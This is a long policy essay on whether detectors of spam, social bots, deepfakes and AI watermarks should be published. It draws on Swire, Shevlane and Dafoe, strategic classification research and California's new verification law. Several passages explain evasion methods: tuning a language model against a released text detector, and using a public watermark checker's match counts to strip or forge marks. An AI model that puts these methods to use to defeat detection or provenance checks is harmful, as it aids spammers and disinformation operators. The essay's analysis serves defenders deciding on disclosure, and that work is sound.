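SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* adds that rules that look excellent on one person's mail often reveal weaknesses when other people test them. The developers keep information secret when police need it to convict a spammer. Otherwise they publish it and rely on sending out new rules quickly.

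### What large providers publish

Google keeps Gmail's classifiers private but publishes totals for the email they block. Kumaran wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (October 2023) that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* now gives a figure of nearly 10 million a minute, which is about the same rate. At 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted emails a day could still get through.

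In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reported that a new language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, blocked 20% more spam than before. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same mail, so either spam grew or the two figures measure different things. Outsiders can't check which, for the same reason that they can't check Meta's figures for fake accounts.

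Google does publish its requirements for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Since February 2024, these senders have had to offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail, keep complaints low, and prove where their mail comes from. Three standards supply the proof:

- **SPF:** the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
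- **DKIM:** the sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has posted.
- **DMARC:** the domain in the visible "From" line has to match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and the owner states what receivers should do with mail that fails.

A criminal who wants to send mail as the bank can read these standards in full and still fail, because he doesn't have the bank's key or control its servers. Google can therefore be very open about failures. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender who fails SPF gets an error code that identifies SPF as the reason. Immediate feedback with a reason would normally be a strong training signal for evaders, but here it helps honest senders fix their settings without helping an impostor pass. Google began enforcing the rules more strictly in November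 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

Authentication only shows who sent a message, so a spammer can pass it by registering his own domain and setting it up properly. But recipients' complaints then count against that domain. Google tells bulk senders to keep their spam complaint rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, and high rates make it harder to reach the inbox. The spammer can read these limits too, but he can only stay under them by sending mail that few people object to or by buying new domains.

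Unauthenticated mail fell 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, according to Kumaran. After the 2024 rules it fell another 65%, or 265 billion fewer messages that year, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice (Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, citing Google's figures). These figures measure compliance rather than how much spam the rules stopped, since many of the senders were ordinary companies fixing their settings, and spammers can authenticate too.

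### Blocklists

A mail server can check whether a blocklist includes the internet address that is trying to send it a message, and the lookup reveals nothing else. Spammers can check their own addresses in the same way. If an address is listed, it has become useless to them, and their only remedy is to get another.

Spamhaus, a large blocklist operator, runs the XBL, a list of hijacked home computers that relay spam. SpamAssassin has rules that check the XBL, and its developers call rules of this type effectively impossible to evade. That is slightly overstated, because a newly hijacked computer can relay spam until the XBL lists it. Still, a blocklist's verdicts are much less useful to an evader than a text filter's, because he can easily reword a message but needs another computer to get a new address.

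### Filters that differ from the published one

Graham asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how his filter worked. He answered that each user should train their own copy. In his mail, the word "Lisp", a programming language, appeared often in genuine messages and never in spam, so it worked almost like a password. A spammer who tunes his messages against the published starting version can't discover that word from it, and the word would be different for another user.

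SpamAssassin's statistical component gives no score until it has learned from at least 200 spam and 200 genuine messages, so a freshly downloaded copy lacks the weights that a working installation has built up. On the mailing list of SpamBayes, another trainable filter, someone replying under the heading *spammers have found work around?* argued that spammers earn more by fooling one filter that protects many people. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) found that the variety of filters makes any one attack less likely to work everywhere.

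Training a personal filter requires labelled mail from that person. Lowd and Meek had too little labelled mail from each Hotmail user, so they trained a single filter for everyone. Adding a few dozen words to a spam message could defeat that filter.

Retraining also has a weakness, because a filter trained on spam full of innocent words starts to treat those words as suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which a filter trained on such spam flagged more genuine mail. Suggested remedies include ignoring common words and giving less weight to words a spammer could guess a user would write.

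### Spam written by language models

Language models remove the need for padding, since they can write the whole message in ordinary words. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By April 2025, AI was writing about 51% of the spam, but much less of the targeted fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier (ITdaily's *AI generates half of all spam in your inbox*). Spammers also used AI to produce variants and see which persuaded people or got past security software, and the researchers found signs that attackers used it to polish their emails.

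Defenders need examples of machine-written mail to test their filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) presents 23,100 variants of real emails, written by language models and labelled as phishing, spam or valid. The dataset and the program that generates it are public, so anyone can use them, including a spammer who wants to train a stand-in filter.

Academic research on machine-written phishing has concentrated on persuasion. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified 35 studies that used language models to produce phishing messages. Only about seven focused mainly on getting past detectors. Most of the others focused on making the messages more convincing, or on getting a model to write them at all. Efforts to make messages more convincing may well succeed. In the 7,700-person experiment reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing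 using Large Language Models*, messages built from web searches about each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones.

Personalised messages could also weaken personal filters, although that experiment measured clicks, not filtering. A model that looked up Graham would find out about Lisp and mention it, which would help the spam get through because his filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail.

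### What carries over to social bots

Personal filters carry over badly from email spam to social media bots. When a platform suspends an account, it disappears for everyone, so one detector protects the whole audience. Bot operators are in the position spammers were in with AOL, where a single evasion reached millions of people and justified a lot of testing. A platform could let each user train a filter for their own feed or replies, but this would hide the bots only from people who used it. Everyone else would still see the bots, which would also still raise a post's view count.

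Updating carries over from spam filtering to bot detection, and platforms gain more from it than email providers do. An email filter has to classify a message before the recipient reads it, but a bot account stays on the platform with its history, so next month's detector can catch it using last month's posts. This only works if someone maintains the detector. Botometer's stored scores are fixed, so a bot operator can study them for as long as he likes.

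Bot detection has no direct equivalent of sender authentication. SPF and DKIM catch a sender who pretends to be someone else's domain, but a bot posts from its own account, which the platform already knows from the login. The platform needs to know whether a person is behind the account, and no signature on a post can show that. A verification badge came closer while Twitter chose who got one, but anyone can now buy it. Platforms can still use internet addresses much as spam blocklists do, because an operator with 200 accounts has to connect from somewhere.

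Complaints are also a weaker signal for political bots than for spam. Few people want spam, so a high complaint rate is strong evidence that an email sender is a spammer. A political bot's followers may like its posts and have no reason to complain.

Wording is also less useful for detecting political bots than for detecting spam. Graham thought filters would eventually win because spam has to make a sales pitch, and a pitch uses words that ordinary mail mostly doesn't. A bot that repeats a political slogan uses the same words as the sincere supporters it imitates, so even an exact copy of Graham's filter, trained on each user's own feed, would have little basis for telling them apart.

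## When disclosure helps the defender more than the attacker

Some defences work even when attackers know their design, while others depend on secrecy. A bot detector resembles both a cipher, whose design can safely be public, and a wiretap, whose target must not know about it.

### Why a cipher can be public

In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing any trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security should depend only on its key and its designers should assume everything else is public. He also draws a more general rule from Kerckhoffs. Any secret is a potential weak point, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

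A cipher can meet this standard because its key is small and separate from its design. A thief who copies a bank's encryption software learns how the bank scrambles its messages, but he still has to find the key among more possibilities than any computer can try. If he steals the key too, the bank generates another, and the old one doesn't help him find the new one.

Unlike an encryption system, a published classifier has no secret key, so anyone with its weights and threshold can calculate an account's score before creating the account. If the owner keeps the threshold secret, an evader can still aim for a much lower score than he probably needs. Replacing the weights also protects less than replacing an encryption key, because evasion learned against the old detector may work on the new one.

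Evading a detector is easier than breaking a good cipher, which requires solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An evader only has to produce something that looks like the work of a genuine user, and millions of genuine users provide examples in public every day.

### Pits and cameras

The law professor Peter Swire argues in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) that hiding a defence works best against a first attack, and badly if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. He gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will step round it.

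Attackers can target firewalls, mass-market software and encryption repeatedly with little effort. Swire cites a US military figure of more than 10,000 attacks on military computer systems each month. Bot detectors face the same kind of attack, since operators learn from the accounts they lose and can share or sell what they find. On this reasoning, keeping a detector secret gives it little lasting protection.

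Swire makes an exception for surveillance, however. People can walk past a hidden camera every day without learning that it exists, so it works as well on the hundredth intruder as on the first. He concludes that openness might suit firewalls and packaged software but not wiretaps or *intrusion detection*, which watches a computer system for signs of a break-in. A bot detector does much the same job. It works like a hidden camera while the platform only watches accounts, but more like a pit once the platform starts removing them.

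Intelligence services have long had to use what they learn without revealing how they learned it. Before the United States entered the First World War, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico the return of territory it had lost to the United States. The British wanted the Americans to know about the offer, but didn't want Germany to learn that they had broken its code. They made the leak look as if it came from inside the Mexican government. A platform that waits a few weeks and then suspends many accounts at once is also trying to hide how it detected them.

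Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's 2004 article, which classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire thought secrecy suited defenders who can reliably identify one another and have a chain of command to put better defences in place. Openness suits defences with many outside users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act. The same bot detector can fit either description. Meta can install an improved detector on its own servers without telling anyone. Journalists, researchers and small platforms have no common chain of command, and many would never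 receive a privately shared detector.

Using the model requires estimating how much attackers learn from each attempt. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that a defender who underestimates it will wrongly expect attackers to need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard, and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy.

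It is also hard to predict how fast attackers will use published information. The network security experts Swire interviewed in 2001 suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. But *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that researchers disclosed fully with those they disclosed to a limited group, and found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread more widely.

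### The argument over GPT-2 and Grover

AI researchers publicly argued about these questions in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language models but withheld the trained weights of the larger ones, because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the models in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

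Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news so that defenders could study the threat. The team published the code, gave the larger model's weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone several months later. Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's makers, argued that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to know about the attack, and that obscurity doesn't work.

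Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, saying that such models were not dangerous. He later justified releasing his own team's model immediately by saying that such models were dangerous and defenders therefore needed access. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, while OpenAI had waited several.

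Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides borrowed too much from computer security, where a patch can fix a flaw completely and reach most users within weeks. Fake text exploits people's habit of trusting what they read, which nobody can patch. They say the same of a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone.

The argument was about generators, but the Grover team's experiments also bear on detectors. The team ran Grover's articles through a detector and kept only the ones it missed. Those articles were harder to detect, but a detector trained on many such articles did better. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the result as a reason not to make detectors freely available. OpenAI released a text detector in 2019, and Nicks and colleagues later used it as their main target when they tuned a language model to evade detection.

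### What a published bot detector adds for each side

Shevlane and Dafoe propose asking how much a publication adds to what attackers can already do and how much it helps defenders. Some of their factors favour publishing a bot detector more than publishing a text generator, but one counts heavily against publishing the detector.

Evaders could learn much of what a detector reveals from public data on real users, from their own suspended accounts, or by asking a leading language model whether a post looks machine-written. But the argument that evaders already have the information can go too far. Katyal defended releasing his account features partly by noting that earlier papers had described them. If every researcher reasons this way, each paper adds only a little, but together they give evaders a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask instead what policy they want the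 whole field to follow.

Evaders also have to notice a publication and be able to use it. The North Korean hackers who tracked reports about their own servers would probably notice, while the operator of the fox8 botnet didn't even filter out ChatGPT's error messages. A text detector is nearly all an evader needs, because he can use it to tune a language model in a day. An account detector gives him much less of what he needs, since he still has to get accounts, followers and something to post.

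The strongest factor against publication is how easily people can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. In some fields this is barely possible. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example of the same difficulty in the other direction, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone design a better bunker. Turning a detector into an attack is almost automatic, because an evader can reverse its score and use that as a training reward. Defenders can also use evaders' work by retraining on evasive examples, but they have to collect those examples first.

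Some defenders gain more from disclosure than others. Large platforms employ many AI researchers, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect such companies to be the most likely to discover a useful insight on their own. Publishing a detector therefore helps Facebook less than it helps a newsroom. Facebook could still benefit from outside criticism of its own detector, as Botometer's makers could.

For disclosure to help defenders more than attackers, it also needs to lead to a fix. Retraining the detector stops some evasions but not others, and evaders can start again on each new version.

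Shevlane and Dafoe contrast fixes that one organisation can make centrally with those that many people have to make separately. Building owners faced the second kind in 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A platform can spread a fix easily because it only has to update its own detector. However, journalists who downloaded an earlier version may go on using it for years, and evaders can practise on the same version.

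Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out other benefits, such as scientific progress and public accountability. Those benefits matter a great deal for bot detectors, because platforms use detectors to decide whose accounts to remove.

### The operators in the middle

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the published work but could not have discovered its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone."

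The least capable attackers of a bot detector might include someone who runs a few dozen cheap accounts and replaces them when they disappear. The most capable include an intelligence service that can hire researchers and build its own surrogate detector. In between are marketing firms, small political contractors and developers of humanizers, who could tune a model against a downloaded detector but might not collect the data to train their own.

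Each part of a release helps a different group of people. A new scientific idea is most useful to people who could almost have come up with it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since skilled ones could write it from the paper, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. Packaging also affects who benefits, as when Siqi Chen turned the Wikipedia guide to machine writing into a tool that people could install.

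AI coding assistants can now do much of the work of turning a paper into a program, so less skilled operators can use more of what researchers publish. But a language model that can judge text and explain its verdict can also substitute for a published text detector, so operators gain less from the detector's publication. Language models are probably weaker substitutes for account detectors, because they lack access to platforms' private data.

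### How many bots have to adapt

A calculation with invented numbers can show how these factors trade off. Suppose a platform's private detector catches 70% of bots. If the platform publishes it, outsiders find enough mistakes to raise that to 80% for bots that don't adapt, but the detector catches only 30% of bots whose operators study the published version. The share of genuine users wrongly flagged stays the same.

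If a share *a* of the bots adapts, the published detector catches

*0.80(1 − a) + 0.30a = 0.80 − 0.50a*

of them. This is more than 0.70 only if *a* is below 0.20, so publication pays if fewer than 20% of the bots adapt. In general, the break-even share is the gain on bots that don't adapt divided by the gap between the two published catch rates, which here is 0.10 / 0.50.

Retraining raises the break-even share by catching some of the bots that have adapted. Suppose the platform retrains every four weeks, and each new version catches 80% of all bots until the adapting operators learn to evade it. How much the break-even share rises depends on how long they take.

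| Time operators need to evade each version | Average catch rate for adapting bots | Publication pays if fewer than this share adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| One week | 42.5% | 27% |
| Two weeks | 55% | 40% |
| Three weeks | 67.5% | 80% |

If operators need four weeks or more to adapt, publication helps the defender on balance, even if every bot adapts. But an operator who can download each new version on release day and tune a language model against it overnight is close to the top row. An operator who has to build up new accounts may be nearer the bottom.

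The ten-point improvement matters as much as the speed of retraining, and it is the hardest number to justify. If outsiders raised the catch rate only from 70% to 72%, the break-even share would be about 5%. Critics found many mistakes in Botometer but did not measure how much their findings improved its catch rate. The large drop for adapting bots is easier to believe, at least for text, because Nicks and colleagues quickly tuned a model to evade a commercial detector.

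Publishing looks better when two other effects are counted. Operators also learn from a secret detector's removals, and if this lowers its catch rate to 65%, the break-even share of bots that adapt rises to 30%. Publishing may also help other platforms catch bots. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 bots are on the large platform and 100 are on a small one with no detector. Keeping the detector private catches 630 bots. Publishing it catches 800 if none adapt and 300 if all do, so publishing catches more as long as fewer than 34% adapt.

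The outcome depends on the share of bots that adapt, not the share of operators who do. If five operators in 100 adapt and run 60 bots each, while the other 95 run five each, 39% of the bots adapt. The operators with the most bots also have the most to gain from studying a detector. A survey showing that few operators read research papers would therefore not settle whether disclosure helps the defender more.

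### Rules that people can adjust to

The calculation treats adapting as something an operator either does or doesn't do. Economists and computer scientists have modelled that choice in work on *strategic classification*, where those being classified weigh the benefit of passing against the effort and expense of changing. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because it predicts success. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

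The owner of a published rule can make it strict enough that evading it costs more than it earns. Suppose that genuine users' accounts are usually more than a year old, that passing as genuine is worth $5 to an operator, and that each year of age adds $2 to the price of an account he buys. If the rule requires a one-year-old account, he can satisfy it for $2, so he buys one. If it requires a three-year-old account, he would have to spend $6, so he gives up. But the stricter rule also shuts out genuine people who joined in the past three years, and they are unlikely to buy an older account to get in.

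Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. Half of the reviews were spam. They used 15 features and estimated how hard each would be for a spammer to change. The number of words or capital letters was easy to change. Gaining followers was rated ten times harder, as was removing a link or telephone number, because the spam then loses its purpose. When simulated spammers adjusted their reviews, a rule that anticipated the changes beat a standard classifier, even with only a little gaming and with wrong estimates of the difficulty.

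The researchers chose the costs themselves and called the values rather arbitrary, so the experiment shows how a published rule can still work when people game it, but not how well such a rule would work against real spammers. They also acknowledged that in some cases the analysis might show that secrecy is necessary.

Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens if the owner designs such a strict rule and then hides it. They defined the *price of opacity* as the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when it is public. They used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another, and had simulated applicants guess the rule from other people's results. When applicants had seen only a few results, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. When each had seen 4,096 results, hiding it still raised the error rate by about four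 points.

The extra errors came from applicants' wrong guesses about the rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the rule can only turn acceptances into rejections. This raises the error rate if the newly rejected people deserved to pass.

Hiding the rule can therefore help the defender, and for a bot detector it probably does. Most genuine users never think about the detector, so they lose little by not knowing the rule. Those who would change their behaviour to match it are mainly bot operators, whose bots the detector is meant to reject. Hiding the rule hurts the defender if a platform sets a strict rule and relies on genuine users to adjust, for example by completing their profiles, because they have to know what to change.

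Publishing part of a rule can lead to fewer errors than publishing all of it. In an example from *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, two-thirds of people are qualified, and an unqualified person loses 0.75 by imitating them and gains 1 by passing. If he knows the rule, he imitates them and passes, so the owner misjudges a third of the population. Suppose instead that the owner reveals only that it uses one of two rules, the real one or another that passes people who look as he does now. If he thinks the two are equally likely, imitation doesn't improve his chances, so he stays as he is and the real rule rejects him.

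This works because each person chooses only once, but an operator could send one account of each kind and see which survived. In Swire's terms, the partial secret protects the owner against a first attack but not against repeated ones.

### Whether costly signals survive publication

These models suggest that publication should hurt a detector less if it relies on signals that are hard to fake. Coordination between accounts is the usual example, because an operator needs his bots to work together. The evidence supports the general idea but not the assumption that all group signals are hard to fake.

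GenBot is the clearest counterexample, since it needed only a description of a group detector's method to evade it. Changing the order of posts and replies took almost no effort, at least in a simulation where nobody had to write them. Networks of follows may also be easy to fake, as GraphMind's were.

Jin and Liao's simulation gives better support for the idea. Once the bots had to get views as well as evade detection, the graph network caught most bots of the design that had previously evaded it best, while the random forest still missed nearly all the bots of at least one design. The bots could always see their scores, which is more feedback than most publications would give, but they could not reliably get views while evading the graph network. However, the graph network also flagged too many real people for a platform to suspend every account it flagged.

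Whether disclosure helps the defender more than the attacker depends on how much the operator loses by changing the signal. The bots that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome reposted his messages within minutes. Their operator could have spread the reposts over several days, but fewer people would have seen the messages. A bot that only needs to look popular to anyone who checks its profile would lose almost nothing from the same delay.

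Grimme's *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (2026) describes a detector that might impose this kind of burden. It scores each message for signs of machine writing, then combines the scores by user, period and topic to find small campaigns. It recovered campaigns that Grimme had planted among real messages, and found growing amounts of machine-written content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US presidential election. To evade the second stage, an operator would have to spread messages over more accounts, time or topics, any of which would probably weaken the campaign.

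But an operator might be able to attack the first stage instead. The best message detector in Grimme's tests was RoBERTa, the same type of model as the OpenAI detector that Nicks and colleagues evaded. If messages tuned to evade detection all scored as human, the second stage would have little to combine, so beating the first stage could be enough to defeat the whole detector. Grimme's study tested how well the method finds campaigns, but not how well it resists operators who know about it.

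The cost of faking a signal also changes. A verification badge was very hard for a fake account to get until Twitter began selling badges. Language models have made it easy to give 200 accounts different wording. An owner deciding whether to publish a detector would need to estimate what each signal costs to fake now, and allow for a state-backed operator who will pay more than someone selling followers.

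When bots have to give up a lot to evade a signal, the break-even point can change a good deal. Suppose the adapting bots in the basic example still get caught only 30% of the time, but lose half their reach by adapting. The 70% that escape then do as much harm as 35% would at full reach. Publication reduces the total harm as long as fewer than 67% of the bots adapt, compared with 20% when adapting doesn't reduce their reach.

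## Ways to release part of a detector, and laws that require public ones

An owner who thinks full publication would help evaders too much can release part of a detector, or release all of it to a few people. Lawmakers have begun to make this choice for detectors that find the marks AI companies put in their own output. California requires these companies to offer free public checkers for images, video and audio, and the EU has a similar scheme that also covers text.

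### What each partial release gives away

| Option | What checkers get | What evaders get |
|---|---|---|
| Method without trained weights | Researchers can criticise and rebuild it; newsrooms can't run it | A plan for a surrogate, if they can find training data |
| Vetted access with query limits and logs | A working detector for those the owner admits | Little, unless they steal or borrow an account |
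| Weak public version, strong private one | A basic tool for everyone and a good one for a few | Practice against the weak version |
| Delayed publication | A head start for trusted users | Nothing at first, then everything |
| Outside audit with published error rates | Knowledge of how far to trust the detector, but no tool | Hints about where it is weakest |
| Coarse answers in place of scores | A verdict without its strength or reasons | Less information from each query |

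Several of these ideas come from workshops held by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, news organisations and campaign groups. Its *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* describes the plan its steering committee recommended for the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Entrants would publish papers about the winning methods but hold back the code and trained models for perhaps six months to a year. Trusted organisations would get a licence to use the code and models immediately.

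The delay gives trusted users an advantage, but the detector is eventually published in full, which harms the defence least if the owner has replaced it by then. Generators also improve during the delay, so a year-old deepfake detector may work poorly for a journalist. Delayed release is therefore better for researchers checking published claims than for newsrooms checking this week's video.

Partnership on AI suggested that detectors offered through a website or program limit each user to the number of requests a person might reasonably make. One expert at its workshop thought that someone with unlimited access could build a generator that fooled a detector within a day. The group considered unauthorised access nearly certain for any tool in worldwide use, so the limit has to work even after someone steals a password. At 50 checks a day, one stolen account would take 200 days to supply the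 10,000 queries that were more than enough for Nicks and colleagues to tune a language model. Twenty accounts would take ten days. The owner therefore has to check the logs for accounts working together, which is a form of bot detection.

Releasing a weak version of a detector is safe only if learning to evade it doesn't help people evade the strong one. The evidence on text detectors is mildly encouraging, since tuning a model against the two detectors it fooled most completely barely helped it evade others. But those detectors had different makers. If an owner trains a smaller copy on the same data, both versions will probably miss the same things, so the public version should use different data or signals.

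An outside audit could answer many of critics' questions about Botometer, though it would not give the public a tool. The auditor would run the private detector on accounts it knows belong to real people, such as legislators, and publish the share that the detector flags. Evaders learn almost nothing from one overall figure, but they learn more from a breakdown, because an operator who reads that a detector misses half of the fakes in Tagalog knows which language to use. Audits also go out of date when the owner retrains the detector, and Botometer's results for members of Congress changed almost completely in about a year.

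Coarse answers protect a detector by withholding the details many fact-checkers need most. In *TRIED*, a benchmark from the human rights organisation WITNESS, anlen and Wojciak report that fact-checkers already find bare confidence scores hard to interpret. They recommend that tools point to the moments and regions that were manipulated, list the kinds of manipulation they can detect and describe their training data. The same information would be useful to an evader. An owner can give explanations to vetted users and only a verdict to everyone else, but this brings back the problem of deciding whom to vet.

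### Open tools with private rules

Another option is to publish a detector's software but keep its rules private. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox helped launch in February 2025, gives away moderation software that small platforms would struggle to build. One of its tools, Osprey, began at Discord and lets a platform's staff write rules and run them on user activity. OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable language model released in October 2025 that checks posts against a policy the platform writes.

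An evader can download the same software without learning which rules a particular platform runs on it. Those rules are a little like a cipher's key, but they protect much less, because an evader can guess sensible rules or infer them from the accounts he loses. He can also write his own policy, give it to the downloaded model and use the result as a surrogate for the platform's detector. Open tools like these should suit small platforms best, since those platforms currently have no detector to protect.

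### Tiered access through civil society hubs

Leibowicz and colleagues proposed combining several partial releases. A small group of trusted organisations that build and run detectors would share the strongest models. Civil society hubs would get weaker versions as an online service, with query limits and monitoring. Each hub would vet the journalists, fact-checkers and campaigners in its network, give them access and fund their use of it. The hub could pass any potentially very harmful video they found to organisations with better detectors.

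Offering a detector as an online service resembles the Traffic Light Protocol that malware analysts use, but it gives the owner more control, because the owner can cut off a careless user but nobody can take back a file that a recipient has passed on.

The proposal encourages hubs to share access as widely as possible, but threatens them with losing it if they vet people badly. A hub that could lose its access over one stolen password has a good reason to admit only organisations it knows well, and small newsrooms in poor countries are less likely to be among them. Leibowicz and colleagues recognised that restrictions might leave these groups with little access. They thought researchers should aim for fair access as well as a detector that works, though some people might prefer unequal access to everyone having a useless detector.

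Hubs also need money to stay open. The proposal's example of a hub was First Draft, a nonprofit that trained journalists to handle misinformation until it closed in 2022.

WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force lets fact-checkers, journalists and campaigners without a detector send suspicious recordings to forensic specialists for analysis. Stray and colleagues call this "detection on demand" and rank it as more restrictive than giving vetted users accounts on a secure service. Because people choose the cases and handle them one at a time, an evader can't easily use the Force to practise avoiding detection, but it also can't check many items.

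Access to the specialists did not resolve every case. anlen and Wojciak examined cases from March 2023 to April 2025. In one, a video seemed to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, but its quality was too poor for the detectors. In another, models gave inconclusive results on a walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan, because radio audio uses different frequencies from the recordings they were trained on. Tools also perform poorly on local languages, accents and public figures missing from their training data, and on files compressed by messaging apps.

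These failures are a reason to release models, not just access to them. anlen and Wojciak cite research in which open-source deepfake detectors did poorly on real-world fakes but improved significantly after further training on a varied collection of them. A Sudanese newsroom could arrange such training if it had the weights, but not if it could only send files to a website. A partial substitute for weights is to let users upload verified recordings of a public figure, which the detector compares with a suspicious clip. This would help with a faked clip of a president but not with an unknown voice on the radio.

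### Checking for a watermark

Some of these difficulties disappear if the company whose tool makes a fake also marks it. Leibowicz and colleagues pointed out that finding a signature a tool deliberately added is far easier than working out whether an unknown tool made a video. They expected marks to stop people who rely on consumer apps, but not intelligence services.

One of the two main kinds of mark that AI companies use is signed metadata in the C2PA format, also called Content Credentials, which records where a file came from. As with a signature on an email, it is safe to let the public check it, because checking it doesn't help anyone forge one. But anyone can remove the metadata, and a platform may do so by accident when it converts an uploaded file.

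The other kind is a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the content itself. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* explains that in text, when several words would fit, a secret key helps to choose among them, so that over many choices the text matches the key more often than it would by chance. A word that the context requires provides no evidence of a watermark. Only someone with the key can check for the pattern.

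A company can publish its watermarking method if it keeps the key secret, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. Google has released the code for its text watermark, and developers who use it set their own keys. But a public checker lets people who don't have the key use it indirectly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, a text contains 200 choices where a watermark could show, and unmarked text matches the key half the time. The checker flags texts with at least 130 matches, which about one in 70,000 unmarked texts would reach. A marked text has 150 matches.

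An evader without a checker has to reword the text without knowing which changes help. Each choice he rewords has an even chance of matching, so after rewording 80 of the 200 he can expect about 130 matches, and he needs to reword more to be safe. If a checker shows him the number of matches, he can replace one word at a time and keep only the replacements that lower it. Three in eight will, so he needs about 56 tests to find the 21 changes that bring the text down to 129 matches.

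The same checker would help a forger, who could start with a human text that has 100 matches and keep the replacements that raise the count. A quarter of them will, so he would need about 120 tests to get the text flagged as machine-written. In many real systems, changing a word also affects the choices after it, which would alter these figures. Both jobs take longer if the checker hides the count and returns only a verdict.

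Forging is a more serious problem for images, because tiny changes to pixels are invisible. Forged results would help people who want to discredit genuine evidence. In a case that WITNESS handled, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. His claim would have been much more believable if an official checker had flagged the video as fake.

A forger might be able to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated without attacking the watermark. OpenAI warns that its signals do not show how far its tools generated or edited a file, so the forger could ask an image generator for a trivial edit and circulate the marked result.

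### What the companies let people check

OpenAI combines Content Credentials with SynthID, Google's watermark. It has opened a public website for checking images and audio, and a developer interface that lets software submit files directly. Both look only for OpenAI's own signals. Digital Watch's *OpenAI expands verification tools as AI slop blurs digital trust* reports that if they find none, OpenAI won't give a definite verdict, because someone may have removed the signals. This limit is sensible, but an evader can still use the tools to learn whether his removal worked.

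In May 2025 Google offered its SynthID checker only to journalists, other media professionals and researchers, through a waiting list. That November it let Gemini app users ask whether an image carries a SynthID watermark.

Anyone can check a file for its Content Credentials, but Anthropic limits text watermark detection to eligible organisations during a private preview. According to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, these include regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers. Ball objects that an ordinary person who receives a text from Claude can't check it. The same limit protects the key from the kind of testing in the invented example. Treating files and text differently makes sense because public checking gives away much less for signed metadata than for a watermark.

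### California's free verification tool

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote much of it less than two months later. The original version required companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users to provide a free "AI detection tool". SB 1000, which became law on 30 September and took effect immediately, renamed this a "disclosure verification tool". It also removed the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The duty now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, apart from some temporary and narrow exemptions.

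The text of the law, which CalMatters (2026) has published, requires a tool that:

- is free and open to the public;
- assesses whether the company's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file, ignoring minor changes such as cropping;
- reports any information it finds about the file's origin, but generally not personal information;
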